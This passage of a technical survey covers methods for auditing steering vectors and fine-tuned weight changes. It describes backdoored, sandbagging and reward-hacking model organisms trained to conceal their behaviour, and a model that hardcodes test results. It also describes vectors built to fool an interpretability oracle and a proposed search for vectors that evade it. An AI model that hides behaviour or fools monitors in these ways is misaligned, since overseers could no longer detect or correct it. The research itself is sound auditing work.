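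Lek and colleagues also showed that a description can contain useful information without increasing the reconstruction reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and it is described only as horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the description doesn't improve any single guess. The expected squared error is 2 with or without it. Similarly, a description that placed a steering vector on a scale from rude to polite, without giving its direction, might receive no reward.

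Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text, and the reconstructor must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the reconstructor can now use the word "horizontal" to tell that the original was right, so the verbaliser gets credit for the word. Averaging over many noise levels gives the full reward.

| Model | Unsupported or false claims, standard training | Unsupported or false claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard training | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
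|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The improvement came with almost no loss in classification accuracy, but most claims still lacked support. The new reward still measures how well a text predicts the activation, so unsupported wording can increase it. Lek and colleagues say that differences in how they ran the models limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the new objective.

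### Claims that the reconstruction doesn't depend on

If false claims made reconstruction worse, a good reconstruction score would be some evidence that the description was accurate. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this on the released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative and measuring how much the score fell. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 specific claims.

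This figure is a lower bound, because the test misses some claims that matter. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even if the main test were no more sensitive than that, the corrected figure would be only about 7.5%. Paraphrasing a description barely changed its score, while hiding its content words made the score much worse, so the score seems to depend on the general subject. In a separate probe, specific facts were much harder to recover from the activations than the gist was, so the verbaliser may be adding details that the activation doesn't contain.

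Dingeto found a different problem in small models trained on template stories, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false wordings that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. For example, a pair might use "mirror" for stories set at night. Someone reading the description would be misled, even though the reconstruction would be good. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never seen this verbaliser's output, the share of coded claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

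Private codes are probably a smaller problem in the large NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and each change reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. These changes should have broken any code that depended on exact wording. Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. This doesn't help someone who has been given a finished model and vector.

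### Identifying a vector without describing it

In *Natural language autoencoders*, its public announcement of the method, Anthropic calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. In their example, one part of a description lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The list of words may be enough to identify the vector, in which case the interpretation could be missing or false with little effect on the reconstruction.

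Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Let the true vector point along $(4, 3, 0)$, and suppose the reconstructor turns three descriptions into these vectors:

| Description | Rebuilt vector | Cosine with the true vector |
|---|---|---|
| Active on "sorry" and "unfortunately" | (4, 3, 0) | 1.000 |
| The same, and it guesses the reader's social class | (4, 3, 0.5) | 0.995 |
| The same, and it softens bad news | (4, 3, 1) | 0.981 |

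If the vector does soften bad news, the false account scores higher than the true one, because its extra words happen to move the rebuilt vector less. Steering would distinguish the two accounts. Someone could add the vector while the model writes a rejection letter to a job applicant and see whether the letter becomes gentler or starts to make assumptions about the applicant's class.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. Deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. However, deleting false claims related to the text also hurt more than deleting unrelated false ones, as expected if the score depends on closeness to the right region rather than truth. All of those claims were about the text, so the test doesn't cover claims about the model's reasoning. The edit from "rewarded" to "penalised" is better evidence, because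 it changed the situation described and the model's choices changed accordingly. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word merely led the reconstructor to a different region, and that only the steering showed what the region did.

Their argument proves that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, but their examples can't show how often a description that gives a good reconstruction is false. They admit, for instance, that two phrases for Texas would not lead to exactly the same reconstruction in practice. The reconstructor is also built from the model's own layers, which may well represent "about to refuse" and "about to comply" quite differently, so a description that confused the two could lose a lot of reward.

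### What carries over to a bare vector

The objection that the reading model only recovers the input text is much weaker for a bare steering vector, which has no input text. The model might still recover the kind of text used to make the vector, and that may even be useful. If someone made the vector by contrasting polite and rude replies, a model that recovers "polite replies" has found the missing label, though not necessarily the vector's effect.

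The reader can still answer from its own knowledge instead of from the vector. An unfamiliar input may leave more room for guessing, and a leading question suggests what to guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian can give a plausible answer without using the activation, while an NLA gets no such hint. Open questions are therefore safer for an unlabelled vector.

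False details are harder to catch in a description of a bare vector than in one of an ordinary activation. With an ordinary activation, an investigator can compare the description with the text, or check which claims reappear at neighbouring tokens, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. A bare vector has no text or neighbouring tokens to check against. The investigator can still draw several descriptions and keep what they share, as Bauer and colleagues did, but the model writing them can repeat the same mistake in each one. Having only one vector can also reduce accuracy. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to change course in its reasoning, the answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50.

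An investigator can compute the reconstruction score for a bare vector by running the description through the reconstructor and comparing the result with $v$. But the reconstructor was trained to produce ordinary activations, so even a correct description of a steering vector could score badly because of the same mismatch that spoiled the direct SAE decompositions.

Despite this mismatch, trained readers can extract some information from vectors unlike their training data. Karvonen and colleagues gave an oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and its base model's on the same harmless prompt, and asked what was happening in the text. From its answers, another model could often identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, although the oracle had never trained on differences. In De Schamphelaere and colleagues' ten-way test on bare steering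 vectors, an NLA did nearly as well as MAEM and far better than the untrained model. However, picking from a list requires only the general subject, which NLAs usually get right.

An investigator can also add the vector to ordinary activations and have the reader describe the result, which looks more like its training data than the vector alone does. Bazzani and Mossing added vectors for 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B. Their NLA had trained on layer 24, but it mentioned the added concept more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18. They also trained an improved version of the NLA further, rewarding true claims about the text and penalising false ones. It then made fewer false claims but was also less likely to mention the added concept.

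### Vectors made to convince an oracle

*Dreaming Vectors*, an informal project of about 20 hours, ran an activation oracle in reverse. Its author started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until the oracle for Gemma 2 9B gave a chosen answer with at least 99% probability. For example, the question might be which group of animals the model was thinking about, and the target answer might be "Bird". The author then added the vector to the ordinary Gemma model at layer 21 to see whether it had the effect the oracle's answer suggested.

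When asked to name five animals, the unsteered model listed an elephant, a giraffe, a dolphin, a tiger and a penguin. With the vector for birds, it listed a sparrow, a robin, a blue jay, a cardinal and a wren. A vector for "fascism" led the model to argue for a strong dictator, which it had previously refused to do. One for "sycophantic" sometimes made it more indulgent toward a user who insisted that 2 + 2 = 5.

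Many other attempts failed. A vector that made the oracle answer "Owl" had almost no effect on the animals the models named, and one for "Business" didn't make an article more about business. The vector for a male user worked only with its sign reversed. Subtracting it changed a list of wedding clothes from a dress and veil to a jacket and tie, while adding it gave a confused mix of both. Another vector for "man" also made the model reply in Dutch. The author roughly estimates, without a blinded judge or a systematic count, that most of the examples showed an effect about 40% of the time.

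The most informative result came from a second search, which again required the oracle to answer "Bird" but also penalised any change to the model's final-layer activations on neutral prompts. The resulting vector was just as effective as the first at making the oracle answer "Bird", but it changed those activations far less (a mean squared difference of about 1.5, compared with 52). The steered model named a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. Even at more than three times the strength, when its output became repetitive, it named no birds. The author ran this search three times with similar results, but couldn't reliably reproduce the failure for other concepts.

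The successes show that the oracle's answers can depend on directions the model uses, since the first search did not use the steered model's output. But the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of that model, so a vector might work just by pushing both models toward the same word. The author thinks this unlikely because the vector goes into the oracle near the first layer and into the model at layer 21, but did not test it. Most of the successful vectors also had a cosine below 0.05 with vectors made from contrasting texts for the same concepts, which is less surprising given Goldman-Wetzler's 800 perpendicular coding vectors.

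The second bird vector shows that an oracle can report a concept with near certainty when the vector doesn't make the model express it. It doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary steering vectors, because it was found by searching for a failure. Vectors made from contrasting texts aren't selected to fool an oracle, and the oracle recognised the concepts in the contrastive vectors that the author tried.

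However, a stranger who shares a vector could run the same kind of search. The bird vector would be harmless, since it does almost nothing. A vector that changed the model's behaviour while the oracle reported nothing unusual would be much more worrying. *Dreaming Vectors* proposes, but does not run, a search for vectors that steer the model without convincing the oracle.

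## What does a weight change reveal when the changed model is run?

A low-rank weight change can contain thousands of read and write directions. Running the changed model shows their combined effect, which reading them one at a time does not. An investigator who also has the original model can run both on the same text and subtract their activations. This reduces the whole weight change to a few vectors that the methods described so far can decode. The investigator can also train the changed model to describe itself. Both approaches have worked well on many model organisms, partly because of how researchers make them.

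### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran an original model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and recorded the residual stream halfway up the stack. For a passage $x$ and token position $j$, the difference is

$$\delta_j(x) = h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)$$

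They averaged this difference over all the passages, separately for each of the first five positions. If three passages give differences of $(2, 1)$, $(2, -1)$ and $(2, 0)$, the average is $(2, 0)$, so only the part they share remains. Because the passages are unrelated to the fine-tuning, the average captures a constant shift that the weight change adds whatever the input.

Minder and colleagues' Activation Difference Lens (ADL) decodes each averaged vector with the logit lens and with Patchscopes. The Patchscopes prompt gets the model to repeat a word, so the next token shows which word the vector resembles. ADL also steers the fine-tuned model with the vector, at the highest strength that keeps the text coherent, which exaggerates a shift the model already has.

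One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training data that consisted only of number sequences. Its decoded tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the model was steered with the vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began with a "cozy cat coffee". The vector revealed an effect of the training that nobody could have found by reading the numbers.

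The tests covered 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty organisms had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six played the word game Taboo, and one was the cat lover. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscopes tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. This range is for the best of the five positions, as judged by a language model that had been given the answer. An investigator without the answer would have to pick out the informative list unaided.

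To test whether the evidence was enough to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning, Minder and colleagues gave it to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also prompt both models. The agent then described the fine-tuning, and a judge given the correct answer graded each description from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
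| ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

(One organism is 3% of 33, so the 1% presumably counts individual runs.)

A grade of 2 is easy to get. For a model trained on bad medical advice, the agent only had to say that the training was medical, not that the advice was bad. For the false-fact models, higher grades required the agent to identify particular claims, such as the instruction to bake cakes at 450 degrees. The agent usually identified the subject of the training, but less often identified what was wrong with the content.

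ADL's advantage over ordinary prompting doesn't seem to depend on a highly capable agent. In a single run with a weaker model that doesn't reason at length, the ADL agent reached grade 2 on 97% of organisms and grade 4 on 60%, compared with 12% and 6% for the best agent without ADL. Prompting alone worked well on the Taboo models, whose responses openly discuss their game.

### Why narrow fine-tunes are easy to read

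If every training document is about baking, a model can predict the documents better by representing "baking" all the time. It has no reason to learn when baking is relevant. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the shift and measuring how well the model then predicted text. At each position they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation along the average difference $\bar\delta$ with the original model's:

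$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{fine-tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert^2}$$

For example, if $\bar\delta = (2, 0)$, the original activation is $(1, 3)$ and the fine-tuned one is $(4, 5)$, the result is $(1, 5)$.

This made all three models tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, but it made Qwen and Llama better at predicting ordinary text. The shift therefore helps with the training data and does harm elsewhere, which is overfitting. Gemma got slightly worse on ordinary text. As a control, unrelated directions were replaced, each the difference between the original model's activations at two random tokens, which is a stricter test than using random vectors. Replacing them had almost no effect on Qwen and Llama, but harmed Gemma about as much as replacing the shift did.

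If sameness in the training data causes the shift, varied data should remove it. Minder and colleagues kept the same 40,000 documents containing false facts and added different amounts of ordinary text. Even 4,000 added passages weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000, no agent had an average score above 2. With 80,000, steered replies were hardly more similar to the fine-tuning documents than unsteered replies were. The models also learned the false facts less firmly, especially Llama, which lost its trace with only 4,000 added passages.

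But whoever trains the model can sometimes weaken the trace and keep the behaviour. When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated chat data into the harmful-advice training, the trace weakened but the models remained misaligned. The agent still did better with ADL than with 50 prompts, so the weaker trace remained useful.

Later work suggests that how interpretable a model organism is depends strongly on how it was trained. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reached this conclusion after implanting each behaviour with up to seven training recipes. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that adding chat data only partly removes the traces left by synthetic documents, and that it even made the activation differences look less natural for a model trained on false baking facts. A researcher who tests a decoding method on only one kind of organism may therefore be measuring the training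 recipe as much as the method.

Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their official chat versions and found no clear sign of ordinary chat tuning in the decoded tokens or the steered text. One apparent exception, in Qwen3 1.7B, came from seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the circumstance", at a single position. They used a public chat dataset because they didn't have the real training data, and this might have hidden a subtler trace.

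The traces were weak in three vision-language models specialised in biomedical, food and satellite images, but the ADL agent still did better with no prompts than an ordinary agent did with 50. The ADL agent did worse when it could send five prompts. It often had the right idea at first, then wasted its prompts describing imaginary pictures to the models.

A narrow fine-tune is detectable even alongside a much larger change. When Minder and colleagues subtracted the model from before chat training, so that the difference also included chat training, the agent identified the subjects of the false facts about as well as before. Full fine-tuning left slightly stronger traces than LoRA, so low rank isn't what causes them. ADL is well suited to weight changes trained on one narrow subject. If it finds nothing, the weight change may still matter, because it may have been trained on varied data.

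### Other ways to decode the differences

Researchers have since replaced ADL's decoders with newer ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* applies the original model's J-lens to the average difference. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses an NLA to describe the differences in words. Neither decoder can recover information that the differences don't contain.

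*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) trains a dictionary instead. A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns from two models' activations together, so it can show which features belong mainly to one of them. This version found features that causally affected the fine-tuned behaviour in all ten narrow fine-tunes it examined, while the alternatives found them in four to six. It found none when comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. That result is reassuring, but the test was lenient because identical models have identical activations, so there were no differences to misinterpret. A harmless fine-tune on varied data would be a harder test.

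### Training a model to describe its own weight change

Goel and colleagues took a different approach with their 4,760 adapters, each with a hidden topic and a trigger code. They trained one more adapter, $A$, that makes a modified model name its own topic. They call this Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). If $M_i$ is the model with the $i$-th weight change, $q$ is the question "What topic were you trained on?" and $y_i$ is the right answer, training minimises

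$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q)$$

where $M_i \oplus A$ is the model with both changes applied. Only $A$ learns, and it has to work for every $M_i$, so it can't just memorise one topic.

Goel and colleagues trained $A$ on 4,660 weight changes and tested it on the other 100. On Qwen3-4B, the modified model's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 with $A$ and 1.21 without it. Another language model, guessing the topic from 20 ordinary conversations, averaged 1.38. Neither baseline used the trigger. When they added the trigger to the conversations, the guesses were about as good as DIT's, so DIT recovers roughly what an investigator would see if they already knew the trigger.

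The adapter also worked on triggers unlike those in its training. When the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code, the adapter averaged 4.66 if the character was at the start of the message and 4.58 if it was at a random position. The adapter also worked on higher-rank weight changes and, less reliably, on full fine-tunes.

The adapter did not transfer to a different kind of task. Goel and colleagues trained each weight change in a second set on 100 news stories written around a single headline, and the adapter had to state that headline.

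| Adapter trained on | Score on hidden topics | Score on headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter, direct question | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter was almost useless on the unfamiliar task. The format of the answers wasn't the cause, because another language model had rewritten them in the expected form. Someone with an unlabelled weight change often doesn't know what kind of change it is, so they wouldn't know which adapter to use.

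DIT also failed to recover triggers. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the trigger's three-digit code instead of the topic, and these got none of the 100 test codes right on any of five models. Random guessing would average about 0.5 correct answers in those 500 attempts, so the adapters may have learned nothing.

Goel and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model can name its payload by switching on some version of the hidden behaviour, but that naming the trigger would require working backwards from whatever detects it. This would explain why DIT did well with unfamiliar triggers, since it may never have needed to represent them. $A$ also alters the model it is supposed to describe, and may interfere with the weight change.

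### Introspection adapters

In April 2026, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues extended DIT to a wider range of behaviours in *Introspection Adapters*. Their main base model was Llama 3.3 70B, and they built 682 model organisms in eight categories. Some misbehave only on certain requests, some have a quirk that shows up rarely, some play harmful roles, and some answer mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. They trained a single introspection adapter to make all of these models describe what they do.

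A second stage of training is meant to discourage invented answers. The adapter writes several reports for organisms it hasn't trained on, and a judge scores their accuracy from 1 to 10. Training then favours a report that scored at least 7 over one that scored at least 2 points lower.

Shenoy and colleagues consider model size the most important of their changes. The share of correct reports on new behaviours from familiar categories rose from 37.7% with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 77.3% with a 14-billion-parameter one. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

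Training on more categories also helped, but mainly with new behaviours in those categories. In the 14-billion-parameter model, going from one category to seven raised the share on these behaviours from 20.5% to 64.4%. On a separate benchmark of unfamiliar organisms, the share rose only from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories, and adding more didn't improve it.

Even very small adapters worked well. One steering vector at one layer raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the baseline, and a rank-1 adapter at one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues infer that the models already represent what they have learned and need only a small change to report it.

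The adapters seem to share DIT's difficulty with triggers. Shenoy and colleagues tested nine models that comply with harmful requests only when the requests are in a cipher. Another language model condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses. One of the five was right in 57.8% of runs, and seven of the nine models had a right guess at least once. The reports described a model that no longer refused harmful requests, but they didn't mention the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the model never learned to write.

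### AuditBench

The benchmark of unfamiliar organisms was *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), built to compare methods for finding hidden behaviours. Its main set has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. One model always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

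Each of the 56 models was trained to have one of 14 behaviours. A transcript-trained model learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. A document-trained model learned from 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. Every model was then trained not to confess, using either supervised training on evasive replies or KTO, which also penalises confessions. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of these methods.

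How often a model confessed to a behaviour depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained into it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before the training against confession, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. After that training, which used KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, in which another language model wrote many varied openings for the target model to complete as plain text. The gains were mostly on models trained on plain-text documents.

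Tools that look inside the model helped mainly on the easiest targets. On document-trained models with the supervised training against confession, five such tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On transcript-trained models with the same training against confession, they raised it from 33.5% to 34.4%. On models trained with KTO, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone.

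### Why accurate tools didn't always help

A tool can produce the right evidence without leading an agent to the right answer, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They first tested each tool alone by asking a judge whether the tool's output pointed to the true behaviour. But the judge already knew the behaviour, so its task was easier than that of an agent, which has to work out the behaviour from the evidence.

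For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. An SAE picked out features related to input and output formats in competitive programming, which is a good hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating.

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Other tools distracted the agents that used them. Steering models toward honesty, for example, often made the models admit to faults they didn't have, and agents with this tool succeeded in only 22.3% of runs, well below the rate with chat alone.

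Some tools made a clear difference on particular models. For a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, SAE features about regulation and AI governance raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16, and activation oracles raised them to 14 in 16. Internal evidence can therefore help an agent, but the averages suggest that it doesn't do so reliably.

### Correct reports, invented reports and a missed aim

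Shenoy and colleagues gave the AuditBench agent their introspection adapter as its extra tool. The agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% with the next best method and 44% with activation oracles. The adapter's lead over prompting methods may be smaller than this, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models (89%), so the agent missed some behaviours that the adapter had correctly described.

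The adapter also tends to give false reports when a model has none of the trained behaviours, naming ones from its own training set instead. This was especially common when Shenoy and colleagues applied it to the unmodified Llama. Its reports partly reflect the examples it was trained on. Adding 100 harmless role-playing organisms to the training set was associated with a drop in correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the adapter had become less likely to report anything harmful.

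A single report can therefore be weak evidence. In an earlier study by the UK AI Security Institute, ten detection methods failed to identify two models that deliberately underperform on tests. The adapter reported this kind of behaviour in 33.0% of its answers about those two models, and in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that don't have it. If one model in ten deliberately underperforms, a single such answer raises the probability that a given model does so from 10% to only about 19%. Asking the question many times gives a more reliable rate, but that rate still has to be compared with the rate for models known not to have the behaviour.

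Another weakness is that the adapter revealed only a minority of the behaviours in a model that had many related ones. Reward models score replies during training, and they can have biases, such as preferring a certain style of variable name in Python code. Researchers had trained one model to exploit 52 such biases and to conceal this. When asked 100 general questions, the model reported 2 of the behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it. One of the 16 was a bias that it hadn't been directly trained to exploit.

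The adapter never mentioned the aim that connected the behaviours, which was to get high scores from reward models. It was trained to report one behaviour per model, so reporting 16 is a good result, but its training didn't include explaining why a model has many behaviours. Of the four senses of purpose, it described what the weight change does but missed what the makers of the change intended.

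### Keeping only the largest component

An investigator can try to remove a model's concealment from the weight change instead of training an adapter to overcome it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* does this by singular-value truncation, keeping only the largest term in the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix's change, $\Delta W_1 = \sigma_1 b_1 a_1^\top$.

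The investigator adds $\Delta W_1$, the largest piece of the weight change, to the original model and asks the resulting model about its habits. The investigator hopes that this piece holds the implanted behaviour and that the smaller pieces hold the training not to confess it.

AuditBench is a favourable place to try this. Its makers trained the behaviour and the concealment as two separate adapters and added them together, and in a document-trained adapter examined in detail, most of the matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. Suppose the behaviour contributes $5\,b_1a_1^\top$ to a matrix and the concealment contributes $2\,b_2a_2^\top$, with perpendicular read directions and perpendicular write directions. Truncation then keeps exactly the behaviour. But if both write along the same direction $b$, their sum is

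$$5\,b\,a_1^\top + 2\,b\,a_2^\top = b\,(5a_1 + 2a_2)^\top$$

which is already a single piece, and truncation removes nothing. No general principle makes training put two behaviours in separate pieces.

Researchers tested the method by asking each truncated model 15 questions that invited a confession, and GPT-5 made ten guesses from the replies. Over nine repetitions, the success rate was between 85% and 98% on document-trained models and between 18% and 38% on transcript-trained ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with the AuditBench agent's, because GPT-5 read a fixed set of replies, while the AuditBench agent used a different language model and chose its own questions. Truncation also requires the original model, while most of the AuditBench tools don't.

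The difference between the two kinds of model would fit if truncation mainly undoes the concealment. At best, truncation would then restore a model to its state before it was trained not to confess, and in that state the document-trained models confessed far more often than the other kind. They were also trained on thousands of descriptions of their own behaviour, so some of their apparent self-knowledge may be recall of those documents. Success was lower for behaviours that appear only in special contexts, such as adding flaws to reward functions, than for overt ones such as deferring to the user.

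The same work describes a second method, adversarial decoding, which leaves the weights unchanged. It compares the token scores of the fine-tuned model with those of a reference model and amplifies the differences, so that tokens the fine-tuned model would almost never choose can appear. For example, if "flattery" scores 2 in the fine-tuned model and $-1$ in the reference, adding twice the difference raises its score to 8. Adversarial decoding performed as well as truncation on AuditBench. If the original model is unavailable, the reference can be a model given a prompt about safety.

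On the model with 52 behaviours, keeping one piece per matrix revealed nothing. Keeping more helped a little:

| Pieces kept per matrix | Behaviours correctly named | Reward models mentioned by the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |

The investigator had only ten guesses, so it could name at most ten behaviours. With three pieces, some of the model's replies mentioned reward models, and the investigator began to form theories about them. This was a brief experiment on one model, but it suggests that part of the underlying aim may be recoverable.

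Someone with an unlabelled weight change wouldn't know how many pieces to keep. Stable rank might help them decide, since the matrices in this adapter had much higher stable ranks than AuditBench's, but no one has tested a rule based on it. Keeping only a few pieces could discard something important, such as the twelfth-largest direction, which detected the trigger in Zhong and Raghunathan's backdoored model.

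## Can a low-rank weight change be read without running the model?

An investigator with thousands of adapters to sort may not have time to run each one, and may not want to run a stranger's adapter at all. They can instead examine the weights in the file. These contain a good deal of information about what the adapter learned, but they also depend on arbitrary details of how training stored it.

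### One weight change, many pairs of factors

For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $R$,

$$BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A)$$

so two adapter files with quite different numbers can hold the same weight change. For example, take

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new factors are

$$BR=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R^{-1}A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

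and their product is the same as before. Suppose the first input coordinate is high for French text and the second is high for legal text. From the top row of the first $A$, an investigator would conclude that part of the adapter responds to French. From the top row of the second, they would conclude that this part responds to French but that legal text suppresses it. Yet the two adapters behave identically on every input.

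At rank 1, $R$ is a single number, so only the lengths and signs of the two vectors are ambiguous. Let $a$ be the read direction and $b$ the write direction. In the earlier rank-1 example, the input $(1, 5, 1)$ gives $a \cdot x = 1.4$, and the adapter adds $1.4b$. With $-a$ and $-b$ it adds $(-1.4)(-b)$, which is the same vector. An investigator can easily set the lengths to one but has no natural way to choose the sign. Anyone who projects $b$ onto the vocabulary therefore has to read both ends of the list, without knowing which end the adapter promotes when its trigger is present.

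*W2T* removes most of this ambiguity with the singular value decomposition. Decomposing the full matrix would be slow, so it first applies a QR decomposition, which splits each thin factor into perpendicular columns $Q$ and a small triangular matrix:

$$B = Q_B R_B, \qquad A^\top = Q_A R_A, \qquad \Delta W = Q_B\,(R_B R_A^\top)\,Q_A^\top$$

The matrix in brackets is only $r$ by $r$ and has the same nonzero singular values as $\Delta W$. Multiplying its singular vectors by $Q_B$ and $Q_A$ gives the write and read directions. This took about 0.8 milliseconds per matrix, compared with 73 for the direct method. Both files in the example give the same two pieces, one of strength 2 for the first coordinate and one of strength 1 for the second.

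The two directions of each piece can still change sign together without changing $\Delta W$, and pieces with equal singular values can have their directions rotated among themselves. If $\Delta W$ were twice the identity matrix, the read directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ would be no more correct than $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$. *W2T* chooses the signs and axes by a fixed convention, so equivalent files give the same numbers, but the choice is still arbitrary.

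### Predicting labels from weights

*W2T* turns each singular component of an adapter into a token and trains a small transformer to predict labels for the whole adapter, without running the base model. In its main tests, the labels describe the data each adapter was trained on.

| Adapters | Labels | AUROC | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,177 image adapters, each trained on photos of one person | 40 facial attributes | 0.896 | 50.4% |
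| 11,788 image adapters, each trained on one photo of a bird | 312 bird attributes | 0.737 | 18.3% |
| 20,000 text adapters, each trained on one text | 28 emotions | 0.613 | 5.7% |

(Macro-F1 averages the F1 score over labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.)

The result for language is much weaker, though this may be partly because of how the adapters were trained. Each emotion adapter was trained on a single text between one and four times, so some may have learned almost nothing. The bird adapters had at least 100 training steps on their one photo.

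Removing the ambiguity clearly improves results. On facial attributes, the best network that worked on the raw factors had an AUROC of 0.607. GLNet, an earlier method whose architecture gives the same output for equivalent factors, did about as well as *W2T* (0.895), so how the ambiguity is removed seems to matter less than removing it. *W2T* also kept its accuracy on adapters for a slightly newer version of the image model. In *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, Duszenko and Bielak released a larger collection for this kind of work, with 100,000 adapters covering 264 image classes. Image adapters are usually trained to produce one visual subject, so success with them is only weak evidence about adapters that change how a language model behaves.

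*W2T* predicted the test accuracy of 10,000 adapters, trained on the science quiz ARC-Easy with different settings, with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. But predicting accuracy on a known task doesn't show what an unlabelled adapter was trained to do. A better test used the network trained on ARC-Easy to find adapters trained for the same task as a given one, in a pool that covered four tasks. Its ranking score was 99% for ARC-Challenge, a harder version of the same quiz, and 25% for the school mathematics set GSM8K. A random ranking would also have scored about 25% for GSM8K, because about a quarter of the pool was trained on it.

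The main limitation of *W2T* is that it can assign only labels it was trained on, so an adapter that does something new would still get one of those labels. Training requires thousands of labelled adapters of the same shape, made for the same base model or a close relative.

### Rank-1 changes as pairs of vectors

A rank-1 change to one matrix consists of a read direction and a write direction, so methods that interpret single vectors can be used on it without labelled adapters. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried this with MAEM, their model that writes texts to match a given direction. They trained 48 rank-1 adapters for Qwen3.6-27B, each with a planted trigger. In 32 of them, the trigger is an ordinary word and the payload is three words from an unrelated subject, so that "Norway", for example, makes the model write "rage, hate, destroy". In the other 16, the trigger is a three-digit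 code and the payload is a topic, such as Sleeping Beauty for the code 864. The adapters worked as intended. Those triggered by words responded to 97.7% of new trigger prompts and 2% of control sentences.

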